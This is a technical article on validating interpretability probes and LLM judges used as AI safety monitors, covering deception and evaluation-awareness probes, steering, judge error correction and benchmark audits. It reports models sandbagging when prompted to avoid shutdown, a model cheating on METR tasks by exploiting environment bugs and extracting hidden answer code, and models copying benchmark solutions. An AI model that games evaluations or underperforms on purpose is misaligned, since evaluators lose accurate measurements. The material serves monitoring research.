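A sufficiently flexible probe can learn almost any labelling of its inputs, whether or not the model represents the property. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this for probes that predict each word's part of speech. In their control task, every distinct word gets a random tag from the same set of 45 and keeps it, so "run" might count as an adjective wherever it appears. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising which word has which tag. They defined:

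selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On activations from ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. Cutting the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points.

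The random labels have to be tied to something that recurs in the test data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a control task loosely as random labels for inputs. If a developer tossed a coin for each transcript, no probe could predict the labels of new transcripts. Control accuracy would be about 50% for every probe, and selectivity would add no information beyond the probe's accuracy on the real labels.

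A better control for safety probes is to shuffle the real labels within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) groups them by position in the model's reasoning, because success was more common at earlier positions. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another.

For a deception probe, the groups could be scenarios. Suppose half the transcripts are about insider trading, and 90% of those are deceptive, and half are about customer service, and 10% of those are deceptive. A probe that detects only the scenario will be right 90% of the time on both the real labels and labels shuffled within each scenario, so its selectivity is zero.

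Researchers disagree about how much selectivity shows. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best solution to Hewitt and Liang's control task is pure memorisation, which is unlike any natural language task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new type of probe scored 74.48% on the control task and looked like the least selective tested, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. A low selectivity score is therefore a reason to investigate further, not proof that the probe is bad. A good selectivity score lets the developer rule out one explanation, such as that the probe recognises the scenario, but not that it relies on cues that differ between honest and deceptive transcripts within a scenario.

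### Deleting or rewriting a suspected cue

If developers suspect that a probe relies on a particular phrase, they can delete the phrase from the prompts, run the model again and score the new activations with the same probe. Deleting any text changes the activations somewhat, so they should also run a control in which they delete a random span of equal length instead.

SIEVE (Safety Indicator Evidence Validation Engine), a set of probe checks published by one person in mid-2026, includes a test of whether a probe reads the property it is named for. The tested probe was supposed to detect whether a model represents that it is being monitored. A tag in the system prompt marked the user as free-tier, from which the model could infer that the conversation might be used for training. The probe's AUROC was 1.00. Deleting the tag lowered it to 0.50, while deleting a random span of the same length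 lowered it only to 0.88.

SIEVE concludes that the probe was reading the tag and not the model's internal state. The random span shows that general disruption can't explain the whole drop. But if the tag was the only difference between the two conditions, deleting it made the prompts identical, and no probe could then have scored above chance, even one that read the model's belief about monitoring.

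Rewriting the text is a better way to tell whether a probe detects monitoring awareness or only the tag. Developers can replace the tag with the same information in other words ("this conversation may be used for training"), or keep the tag and state that it has no effect. A probe for monitoring awareness should fire in the first case and not in the second.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) used rewritten prompts to test probes on Llama-3.1-8B. The standard probe was trained to separate benchmark questions from everyday requests of similar length. Another probe was trained on four kinds of prompt, so that format no longer predicted the label. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as an evaluation.

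| Prompts | Standard training | Training on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test items in conversational form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Everyday requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Everyday requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's output clearly depended on format. Rewriting everyday requests in a formal academic tone, without the benchmark layout, had almost no effect. Devbunova concludes that the retrained probe learned the underlying concept, but this is less certain. All the everyday requests, rewritten or not, came from one collection of ChatGPT conversations, so the probe might have learned to recognise their subject matter. Requests from a collection not used in training would be a better test.

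Developers can also keep the phrasing and remove the property. *False Sense of Security* used GPT-4o to replace the harmful part of each prompt with something innocent, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. A probe on Gemma-3-4b classified only 24.4% of the rewritten AdvBench prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the probe classified 82.7% as harmless.

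*PRISM* (2026) suggests a related control, which is to run the same contrast on a task where the target property can't occur. If a probe for faked obedience still separates monitored from unmonitored prompts when the model has nothing to fake, the probe is reading the prompt rather than faked obedience.

Passing these tests supports a statement such as "the result holds when the prompt states the same fact in three other ways", but the probe may still depend on a cue that nobody thought to change.

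### Steering and ablation

To find out whether a direction affects what the model does, developers have to change the activations themselves. A linear probe's weights, scaled to length 1, give a direction d. Steering adds a multiple of d to the activations h, and ablation removes the part of h that lies along d:

steering: h′ = h + α · d

ablation: h′ = h − (h · d) · d

If h = (3, 4) and d = (1, 0), steering with α = 2 gives (5, 4) and ablation gives (0, 4). The developers then compare the model's behaviour with and without each change.

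A large enough change in any direction can disrupt a model, so researchers repeat the experiment with random directions. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) studied how demanding this comparison is in *SteerCheck*, using a direction meant to counter sycophancy in Qwen3-14B. Vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts, so they scaled each vector to change the model's output on unrelated prompts by about the same amount.

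None of 320 random directions had as large an average effect as the real one, but this test is easy to pass because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular to any given direction. Luo and colleagues also built 320 directions from the same example pairs as the real one, randomly swapping which member of each pair counted as positive. Four of these had a larger average effect than the real direction, enough for it to miss the preset 1% significance level. All four pointed in much the same direction as the real one, with cosine similarities above 0.80 (1 would be identical), so missing the cut-off doesn't show that the effect was unspecific. They recommend publishing these similarities alongside the result.

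The number of random directions also limits how small the p-value can be. With 100 directions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, which rises to about 3% after correction for comparing three families of directions, so even a very large effect could not have reached the 1% level.

When steering changes nothing, developers need evidence that it could have changed something. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) specified in advance, as a check, that steering at the point where the model gives its answer should change that answer. It changed none of 400 answers, so the researchers called the experiment uninterpretable instead of reporting that the direction had no effect. The behaviour also has to be common enough to change. In the SIEVE audit, steering the monitoring-awareness probe did no more than steering random directions, but the behaviour almost never occurred even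 without steering, so the author counts the result as inconclusive.

The same caution applies to a result that SIEVE's author cites, in which steering an evaluation-awareness direction recovered under 5% of a behaviour although the direction decoded at about 0.83. It comes from Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. They told Llama-3.3-70B that it was being evaluated on dangerous knowledge and should answer badly to avoid being shut down. This lowered its accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 58.6% to 15.6%. They then measured how much of the loss steering could reverse:

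recovery = (steered accuracy − 15.6%) / (58.6% − 15.6%)

Recovery under 5% means steering raised accuracy by less than 2.2 percentage points. Adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the model was deployed and not under evaluation recovered 83%. The group chose a probe with an AUROC of 0.816 for later experiments, although the best of its six probes had 0.829. The chosen probe was a better detector than random directions (0.517), prompt length (0.584) or a count of special characters (0.598).

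Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't use these representations when it underperforms on the questions. This is plausible because the prompt instructed it to answer badly, and it could follow that instruction without them. But steering too weak to affect the model would have produced the same result. The researchers also steered with features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into more interpretable parts. The best feature recovered 25%, but one for Japanese emoticons recovered 21.8%, which shows why the comparison should include unrelated directions.

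Successful steering shows that the direction can influence behaviour, but not that the model normally uses it. *A necessity check for linear safety probes* points out that a strong push along a merely correlated direction can move activations across a decision boundary. Ablation is better evidence of normal use because it removes something that was already there. If ablating the direction makes a behaviour rarer and ablating random directions does not, the developer can write that the behaviour partly depends on the direction in the conditions tested.

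Detection accuracy is a poor substitute for these experiments. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) removed directions linked to giving in when a user disagrees. Removing a direction with a statistically significant probe score of 0.632 had no effect. Removing one with a score of 0.778, in another model, reduced changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) found almost no correlation between how well an attention head (one component of a layer) predicted insecure code and how much disabling it mattered, which suggests that high accuracy alone is not enough.

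### SIEVE's verdicts

SIEVE combines most of these tests and returns verdicts from a fixed list. The last two verdicts in the table concern ablation, and the others concern detection and steering.

| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Not decodable | The probe doesn't beat chance |
| Surface confounded | Simple text statistics do about as well |
| Intervention ineffective | Steering never moved the model's internal state, so no causal conclusion follows |
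| Not causally sufficient | Steering changes behaviour no more than the controls do |
| Causally sufficient | Steering beats every control, and stronger pushes have larger effects |
| Insufficient protocol | The experiments are too incomplete for any other verdict |
| Necessary | Ablation weakens the behaviour more than ablating a random direction does |
| Not necessary | The behaviour survives ablation |

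The steering controls are random directions, perpendicular directions, and the probe's direction applied at the wrong layer. SIEVE requires at least 50 held-out examples per class for a detection score and at least 20 steered prompts per condition for a null result. The probe must also beat chance by 0.03 and every text baseline by 0.02, using the conservative end of the confidence interval.

To check that SIEVE could return a positive result, its author tested a direction that earlier research had linked to refusals. The probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with matching trigger words at an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.59 for text statistics. Ablating the direction cut the refusal rate from 0.79 to 0.47, while ablating a random direction lowered it by only 0.02. SIEVE's verdict was "necessary", which is a strong word for this result because the model still refused almost half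 the time. Adding the direction raised the refusal rate to 0.98, a larger effect than any control had. Subtracting it changed the rate by 0.18, barely more than the 0.17 for a perpendicular direction, so SIEVE did not return the verdict "causally sufficient".

This is one author's work, and the author chose the cut-offs. The minimum of 20 prompts is low, because steering that changes none of 20 answers could still change up to about 14% of answers in general. The author picked the best of five layers for the refusal probe using the same AUROC that the paper reports, so 0.97 is slightly optimistic. The author admits this and notes that the leading layers scored between 0.95 and 0.967, far above the text baseline. SIEVE can't detect this kind of selection in other people's probes. Choosing the layer within the training data, as *Why2Speak* does, avoids this bias.

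### Whether a monitor needs causal evidence

SIEVE argues that developers who present a probe as a safety monitor should show its causal role as well as its AUROC. It rates a deception probe published by Apollo Research "insufficient protocol" because the published record includes no steering results.

Other researchers reply that a monitor only has to predict, just as a smoke detector is useful although smoke doesn't cause fires. If a probe has acceptable error rates on the traffic it will monitor, its flags are equally accurate whether or not the model uses the direction the probe reads. This argument is strongest for probes that classify the user's request, such as those Kramár's group built for Gemini, because whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack is a fact about the prompt and the model's behaviour doesn't have to depend on it.

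The argument is much weaker when the card describes an internal state. A probe can predict that a model is under evaluation from the format of the prompt, so a correct prediction doesn't show that the model represents being under evaluation. Fomin, David and LeVi tested three methods that might identify a harmful action before the model takes it, and reported negative results in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*.

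Supporters of causal tests also worry that a convenient cue the probe relies on may disappear under new conditions. One probe in *False Sense of Security* was 99.4% accurate on data like its training set but detected none of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, a different dataset. A direction that the model uses to produce a behaviour might be more dependable, since it shouldn't vanish while the behaviour continues. But a model may produce the same behaviour in several ways, as the refusals that survived ablation suggest. If developers can collect examples from the new conditions, testing the probe on them gives better evidence than an ablation under the old ones. Causal evidence is more valuable when they can't collect such examples, for instance when they want to detect a kind of deception that no current model shows.

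The dispute is therefore largely about what the card says the probe is for.

| Wording on the card | Evidence the developer owes |
|---|---|
| "Flags requests for prohibited cyber help in English chat traffic" | Error rates at the threshold on that traffic |
| "Detects sycophancy better than a reading of the words would" | A text baseline that reads the same text and does clearly worse |
| "Detects evaluations in any format" | Results on prompts that vary the format separately from the purpose |
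| "Detects whether the model represents that it is being tested" | A text baseline, a suitable control task, and several rewordings of the cue |
| "Detects the representation that makes the model underperform in tests" | The same, plus steering and ablation against random directions, with proof that the intervention works |
| "Remains accurate against new jailbreaks" | Error rates on jailbreaks that the developers did not use in training |

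A developer who lacks the resources to run a test can describe the probe more narrowly. The monitoring-awareness probe in the SIEVE audit, for example, could be described as "detects whether the system prompt marks the user as free-tier", which would need no steering experiment. Few people would then want the probe, because a text search for the tag does the same job.

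## Validating model judges and automatic checkers

Developers can test a judge much as they test a probe, by editing the text it grades and checking whether the verdict changes when it should. Most measure only the judge's agreement with human labels, which is simpler.

A judge can reach a high kappa with human labels by relying on a cue such as length. In MT-Bench, surface features alone reproduced about two-thirds of the human votes (see the section on inherited labels). Agreement can also be high because the test set contains mostly clear cases. A judge that recognises blatant lies might still miss a single altered number that makes a true statement false.

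### Invariance and sensitivity to change

Chen and colleagues measure two properties of a judge, using pairs of texts that differ by one small edit:

S (invariance) = share of verdicts that stay the same when the edit leaves the target property alone

R (sensitivity) = share of verdicts that change when the edit changes the target property

Suppose a coding agent tells its user that all 12 tests passed, and the log confirms it. Reformatting the agent's message as bullet points should not change a deception judge's verdict. Editing the log to show that one test failed should change it, because the agent has now misreported a result. If the verdict stays the same after 95 of 100 edits of the first kind and changes after 60 of 100 edits of the second kind, then S = 0.95 and R = 0.60.

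A card needs to report both S and R, because very different judges can have the same average of the two. The average is 0.5 for a judge that always answers "honest" and so never changes its verdict (S = 1, R = 0), for one that changes its verdict after every edit (S = 0, R = 1), and for one that tosses a coin. R is evidence of validity only to the extent that it exceeds 1 − S, since a judge that changes its verdict at random after 10% of edits has S = 0.9 and R = 0.1.

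Taking a majority vote over repeated judgements may not help. The vote removes random variation, which raises S, but if the judge overlooks the failed test every time, the majority verdict will contain the same error.

### Seven judges and overstated claims

In a preprint from August 2026, Chen and colleagues measured S and R for seven judges across four domains. The target property was whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some edits widened a claim, such as from one river basin to all basins, and others made it more certain, for example by deleting "may". The control edits changed only formatting, formality or clause order.

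One model wrote the edits and a model from a different family checked them. Three people, without knowing which version was the original, then decided whether each edit changed how much the sentence claimed. The test kept 246 of 288 edits meant to change the claim and 96 of 190 control edits. The judges graded each sentence on a scale, and the researchers set the cut-off for each judge so that S was at least 0.90.

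| Judge | S | R | R for wider claims | R for more certain claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
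| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 |

On average, the judges changed their verdicts after 31.9% of the edits that altered the claim and 5.5% of those that didn't. They were responding to the target property, but they missed about two-thirds of the changes. Llama 4 Scout tied for the highest S and had the lowest R, so a developer choosing the most consistent judge could have picked the least sensitive of the seven. All the judges detected edits that widened a claim more often than edits that made it more certain. They did worst on edits that removed a hedge such as "may", changing their verdicts only 21.0% of the time.

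These results cover only one target property, and most of the judges are small, cheap models, so a larger model checking transcripts for deception could do much better or worse. The values of S are also imprecise. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, kept its verdict on 88 of the 96 control pairs, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.84 to 0.96. The results don't cover length bias, because the researchers excluded the control edits that lengthened a sentence after annotators disagreed about them too often. According to the abstract, pressure to be accurate affects the two kinds of overstatement in opposite ways, but the body of the paper lists this effect as not measured.

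The problem with the longer sentences shows why such a test needs human checks. The model that wrote the edits padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which look like filler but add a claim. In an early batch of 46 padded sentences, most annotators thought 31 differed from the original in how much they claimed. After the researchers added an automatic filter for such phrases, the number fell to 5 of 46. Without the human checks, the test would have penalized judges for detecting real changes.

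Reporting S and R, along with the number of pairs and the kinds of edit, would be a good way to answer the validity question in Chehbouni and colleagues' LLJ Cards.

### Correcting a rate measured by a judge

Suppose a judge flags 12% of 10,000 transcripts as deceptive. An analyst can estimate the true rate with the correction used earlier for the deception probe. Sensitivity here means the judge's true positive rate, not R, and specificity is 1 minus the false positive rate. The observed rate combines correct flags and false alarms:

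observed rate = true rate · sensitivity + (1 − true rate) · (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a raw rate of 12%, a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the estimated true rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75, or 9.3%. Statisticians call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator. For this judge, false alarms and misses cancel out when the true rate is 20%. The raw rate is too high when the true rate is below 20% and too low when it is above.

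The estimate is uncertain partly because people measured the judge's error rates on a limited number of labelled examples. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give this formula for its standard error:

standard error = √( p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² · c(1 − c)/m₀ + t² · s(1 − s)/m₁ ) / (s + c − 1)

Here p is the observed rate, t the corrected rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. The judge graded n transcripts, and people labelled m₀ honest and m₁ deceptive examples to measure its errors. With n = 10,000 and 100 labelled examples of each kind, the standard error is 2.7 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 15%. Lee and colleagues recommend an adjustment for small samples, which changes the interval to about 2% to 14%. An analyst who ignored the judge's errors would report 12% ± 0.6 percentage points, an interval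 that excludes the corrected estimate.

About 94% of the variance here comes from the 100 honest examples, so having the judge grade a million transcripts would barely help. The best split of the same 200 labels, by a rule from Lee's group, is about 157 honest and 43 deceptive examples, which would narrow the margin slightly, from 5.3 to 4.5 points.

It may be better not to use the judge. People would have to read about 1,070 random transcripts to find 100 deceptive ones, and the share of deceptive transcripts in that sample would already give an estimate of 9.3% ± 1.7 points. Lee and colleagues calculated that if a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for it to improve on human labels alone, even in the most favourable case. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough, although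 GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

A method called PPI++ combines the two sources:

estimated rate = human rate in the sample + λ · (share flagged in the rest − share flagged in the sample)

The weight λ depends on the judge's accuracy and is about 0.6 here. If people find deception in 9.0% of the sample, and the judge flags 11.5% of the sample and 12% of the rest, the estimate is 9.0% + 0.6 · 0.5%, or 9.3%. With 1,070 human labels, the margin falls to about 1.3 points. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found PPI++ more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction. However, PPI++ needs a labelled sample from the same population as the new transcripts. Lee and colleagues show that its basic version gives biased estimates if deception is more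 common in the labelled examples than in the new transcripts. The Rogan–Gladen correction allows for such a difference, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

### When the correction fails

The Rogan–Gladen correction divides by Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. When J is small, dividing by it magnifies every other error. If J is 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the specificity can shift the estimate by up to ten points. If J is 0, the formula is undefined. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore assumes that the true positive rate is above the false positive rate.

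The correction can also fail if the judge's error rates change. Lee and colleagues assume that these rates stay the same as long as the judge and its prompt do, but Fiedler shows that they can differ greatly between two models' answers to the same questions. In one test, Mistral Large judged answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, which has an answer key. The judge's J was 0.094 on Gemma's answers and 0.382 on Qwen's.

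| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Gemma was really the better model, but the raw verdicts put Qwen ahead, and the correction with shared error rates made Qwen's lead look even larger. The algebra explains why. If both models have the same error rates, the specificity cancels out of the comparison:

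corrected difference = raw difference / J

For any judge that is imperfect but better than chance, J is between 0 and 1, so dividing the difference by J always enlarges it and can't reverse it. Fiedler's result fits the error rates from Qwen's answers, since −12.7 / 0.382 is about −33. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ found the right winner but overstated the winner's lead, with an interval that excluded the true value.

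Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, and the difference between the two values of J, all with confidence intervals. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, the analyst shouldn't use shared error rates. Shared rates can still mislead when the interval includes zero. For the same judge on mathematics questions, the interval included zero and Gemma's true lead was 0.3 points, but the correction with shared error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind, and the confidence interval for that estimate excluded zero. A judge's card should therefore name the models whose answers the developers used to measure its errors.

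### Checkers that reject correct answers or accept wrong ones

A checker's errors are usually concentrated in particular tasks. A test that requires a specific function name will reject every correct solution that uses a different one. A model that has memorized the original code may pass that test while an equally capable model fails, so an average error rate is a poor basis for correcting their scores.

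A checker's errors can cancel out, because rejecting correct answers lowers a score and accepting wrong ones raises it. Suppose a checker rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones. A model that solves 70% of tasks scores 63% + 6% = 69%, which is nearly accurate, but one that solves 95% scores only 85.5% + 1% = 86.5%. False rejections matter more as models improve, because there are more correct answers to reject.

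The purpose of the score determines which error is more dangerous. If a developer uses a low score to argue that a model lacks a hazardous ability, a checker that rejects correct answers could make the model look safer than it is. If the checker supplies rewards in training, accepting wrong answers teaches the model to produce them.

Developers can estimate how often a judge or checker wrongly passes or fails answers by having experts read a random sample of passes and a random sample of failures. If a model scores 60%, and the experts find that 5% of the passes are wrong and 20% of the failures are correct, the model's true score is about 0.6 · 0.95 + 0.4 · 0.20 = 65%. This estimate is valid only for that model, since another model may fail for different reasons.

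### The audits of SWE-bench and FrontierMath

Three large audits in 2026 found many faults in well-known benchmarks, but their headline percentages are not comparable because the auditors selected the tasks differently.

| Benchmark | Tasks reviewed in depth | Faulty tasks | Share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500, chosen because a model often failed them | At least 82 | At least 16.4% |
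| SWE-bench Pro | 286 of 731, chosen by an automated filter | 200 or 249, depending on the reviewers | 27.4% or 34.1% |
| FrontierMath | Review of the benchmark by AI and people | 147 of 350 | 42% |

In an audit of SWE-bench Verified published in February 2026, OpenAI examined the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any reported fault. At least 59.4% of the 138 had faulty tests or descriptions. In 35.5%, the tests checked for details that the description didn't require. For example, the tests for a problem from the code-checking tool pylint imported a function, get_annotation, which isn't named in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests covered extra features. A problem from the mathematics library SymPy described one bug, but its tests also checked the fixes for two others.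 Three experts had reviewed each problem before the benchmark's release in 2024, so one round of expert review isn't enough to show that a checker is sound.

The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that were difficult for o3. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the share for the whole benchmark would be 16.4%. Auditing problems that a model often fails is a good way to find tests that reject correct answers, but it misses lax tests on problems the model always passes. A pass can also be suspicious. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't, and the model's chain of thought showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

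OpenAI first checked SWE-bench Pro with an automated filter, which flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks based on their instructions, their tests and the models' attempts. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher who read their summaries judged 200 of them broken. A separate review, with five engineers for each task, found 249 broken. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two results. Both results count the 445 unflagged tasks as sound, so the true share could be higher.

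Models can pass broken tasks. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, but the two reviews judged only 65.9% to 72.6% of all tasks sound, so it must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 8% to 14% of the benchmark. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete fixes. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%, the largest disagreement between the two reviews. A model can also pass by finding the answer. According to The Decoder, the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past code changes.

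FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, had mistakes in its problems and answers. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then checked the dataset. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the June 12 version corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

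A wrong answer key rejects every correct answer and accepts a wrong one only if the model makes the same mistake, so correcting the key should mostly raise scores. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the new version shows a significant increase in AI mathematical ability. Unless someone scores the same model on both versions, readers can't tell how much of the difference between an old score and a new one comes from better models and how much from the better key. A checker's card therefore needs a version number and a list of changes.

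The card should also list the rules for submitting an answer, because a model can lose a point under them even if its mathematics is right. In FrontierMath, a model submits a short program that calculates its answer, and the program may run for at most 30 seconds. A model that runs out of tokens before submitting gets zero.

### Scoring rules for cheating

A checker's result can depend heavily on what counts as a success. METR (2026), which tests frontier models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested using the same agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source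 code that detailed the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The model's behaviour is the same in all three rows, but the highest result is at least 24 times the lowest. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success gives the same credit for finding a hidden answer as for doing the work. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate, which partly explains why the interval is so wide.

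METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. A card that gave only "11.3 hours" would leave out both the scoring rule and METR's doubts about the result.

The method for detecting cheating is also an instrument with its own errors. An attempt that cheats without detection counts as a success under every rule. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often models cheat, so the card should include those as well. For an invented test with 1,000 attempts, the entry might be:

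> An attempt counts as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the instructions forbid. A judge reads every attempt, and two people review those it flags. Of 1,000 attempts, the model succeeded without cheating in 500, failed in 200 and cheated in 300. Cheating counts as failure, so the score is 50%. Leaving out the cheating attempts would give 71%, and counting them as successes would give 80%. People also read 50 of the 500 successes, chosen at random, and found 2 cases of cheating that the judge had missed.

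## A card filled in for a published deception probe

In February 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and three colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. Their probe reads the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. According to Jayabahu, the probe's AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999.

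Four studies from 2026 re-examined this kind of probe, but none of them used Apollo's trained weights:

- February: Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, rebuilt the probe on the much smaller Gemma-2-9B and repeated one analysis on Llama-3.3-70B.
- May: Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained new probes on Google's Gemma 3 models, using the same sort of contrast between honest and deceptive prompts.
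- June: Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe on Llama-3.3-70B and about 30 other models.
- September: von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, rebuilt it on Llama-3.3-70B and two Google models.

This card relies on what these later papers report about the original. "Stated" means at least one of them reports the entry directly. "Inferred" means the entry follows from their descriptions or from a rebuilt version. "Absent" means none of them gives the entry, although the original paper or its code may.

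### Training pairs and labels

The developers took simple factual statements, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", and presented each one twice as the model's own answer, once after a system prompt asking for honesty and once after a prompt asking for dishonesty. They dropped the last five tokens of each statement, which cut the example to about "The blue whale is the", before it became true or false. The remaining words are the same in both versions, and the developers trained the probe on their activations to predict which system prompt preceded them.

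The training labels therefore come from the prompt. If all the statements were true, as von Klinski and colleagues say, no training example labelled dishonest contains a lie.

The three groups that rebuilt the probe describe the recipe differently:

| Detail | von Klinski and colleagues | Natarajan and colleagues | Cooney and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word in the second prompt | "dishonest" | "deceptive" | Not quoted |
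| Statements | True | True and false | From a collection of true and false facts |
| Tokens used in training | All but the last five | Average of all but the last five | The last five left after cutting five words |

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different prompts, facts, tokens and layers, and calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained. When they repeated this on Llama-3.3-70B, the pair of system prompts explained 71.0%, the layer 5.8%, the facts 4.5% and the choice of tokens 0.3%. The disagreement about tokens is therefore unlikely to affect AUROC much. The prompts in that experiment differed by far more than one word, but a smaller difference in wording might still affect AUROC, so a card should quote both prompts in full.

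The layer is probably 22. Von Klinski and colleagues found this number by comparing layers on an existing set of deceptive role-plays, a procedure they call consistent with the original one. Their usual method, which uses held-out training data, would have chosen layer 4, where the probe could already tell the two prompts apart as well as at any other layer. If the original developers also reported a test result on the role-plays they used to choose the layer, that result is slightly optimistic.

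The card also has to specify which Apollo probe it covers, because the 2025 paper contains several. This card covers the one trained on pairs of instructions. Another was trained on role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie, and a third uses only the difference between answering "Yes" and "No" to "Are you being deceptive?".

### The threshold and the recall

The probe scores a response by averaging the scores of its tokens. The stated threshold flags 1% of responses to Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions such as requests for summaries or recipes. The hardest negatives for a deception probe are honest answers in situations where the model has a reason to lie, and the 1% rate is weak evidence of how often the probe flags those.

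Cooney and colleagues found that the released code sets the threshold differently from the original paper. The code pools the tokens of all the responses and takes the 99th percentile of their scores, while the paper describes averaging the tokens within each response and setting the threshold on those averages. On Roleplaying, one of the original test sets, the rebuilt probe reached the published recall of 96% with the code's rule and 73.2% with the paper's.

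The two rules can produce different thresholds. Suppose the calibration set has 100 ordinary responses. Of these, 97 are 100 tokens long, and every token scores 0.1. The other three are ten tokens long, and every token scores 0.7 in the first, 0.8 in the second and 0.9 in the third. Only 30 of the 9,730 tokens score above 0.1, so the 99th percentile of the token scores is 0.1. A probe with that threshold flags all three short responses, or 3% of the total. To flag only 1% of responses, the threshold has to be at least 0.8. The pooled rule would catch a deceptive response with an average score of 0.5, but the correct rule would miss it.

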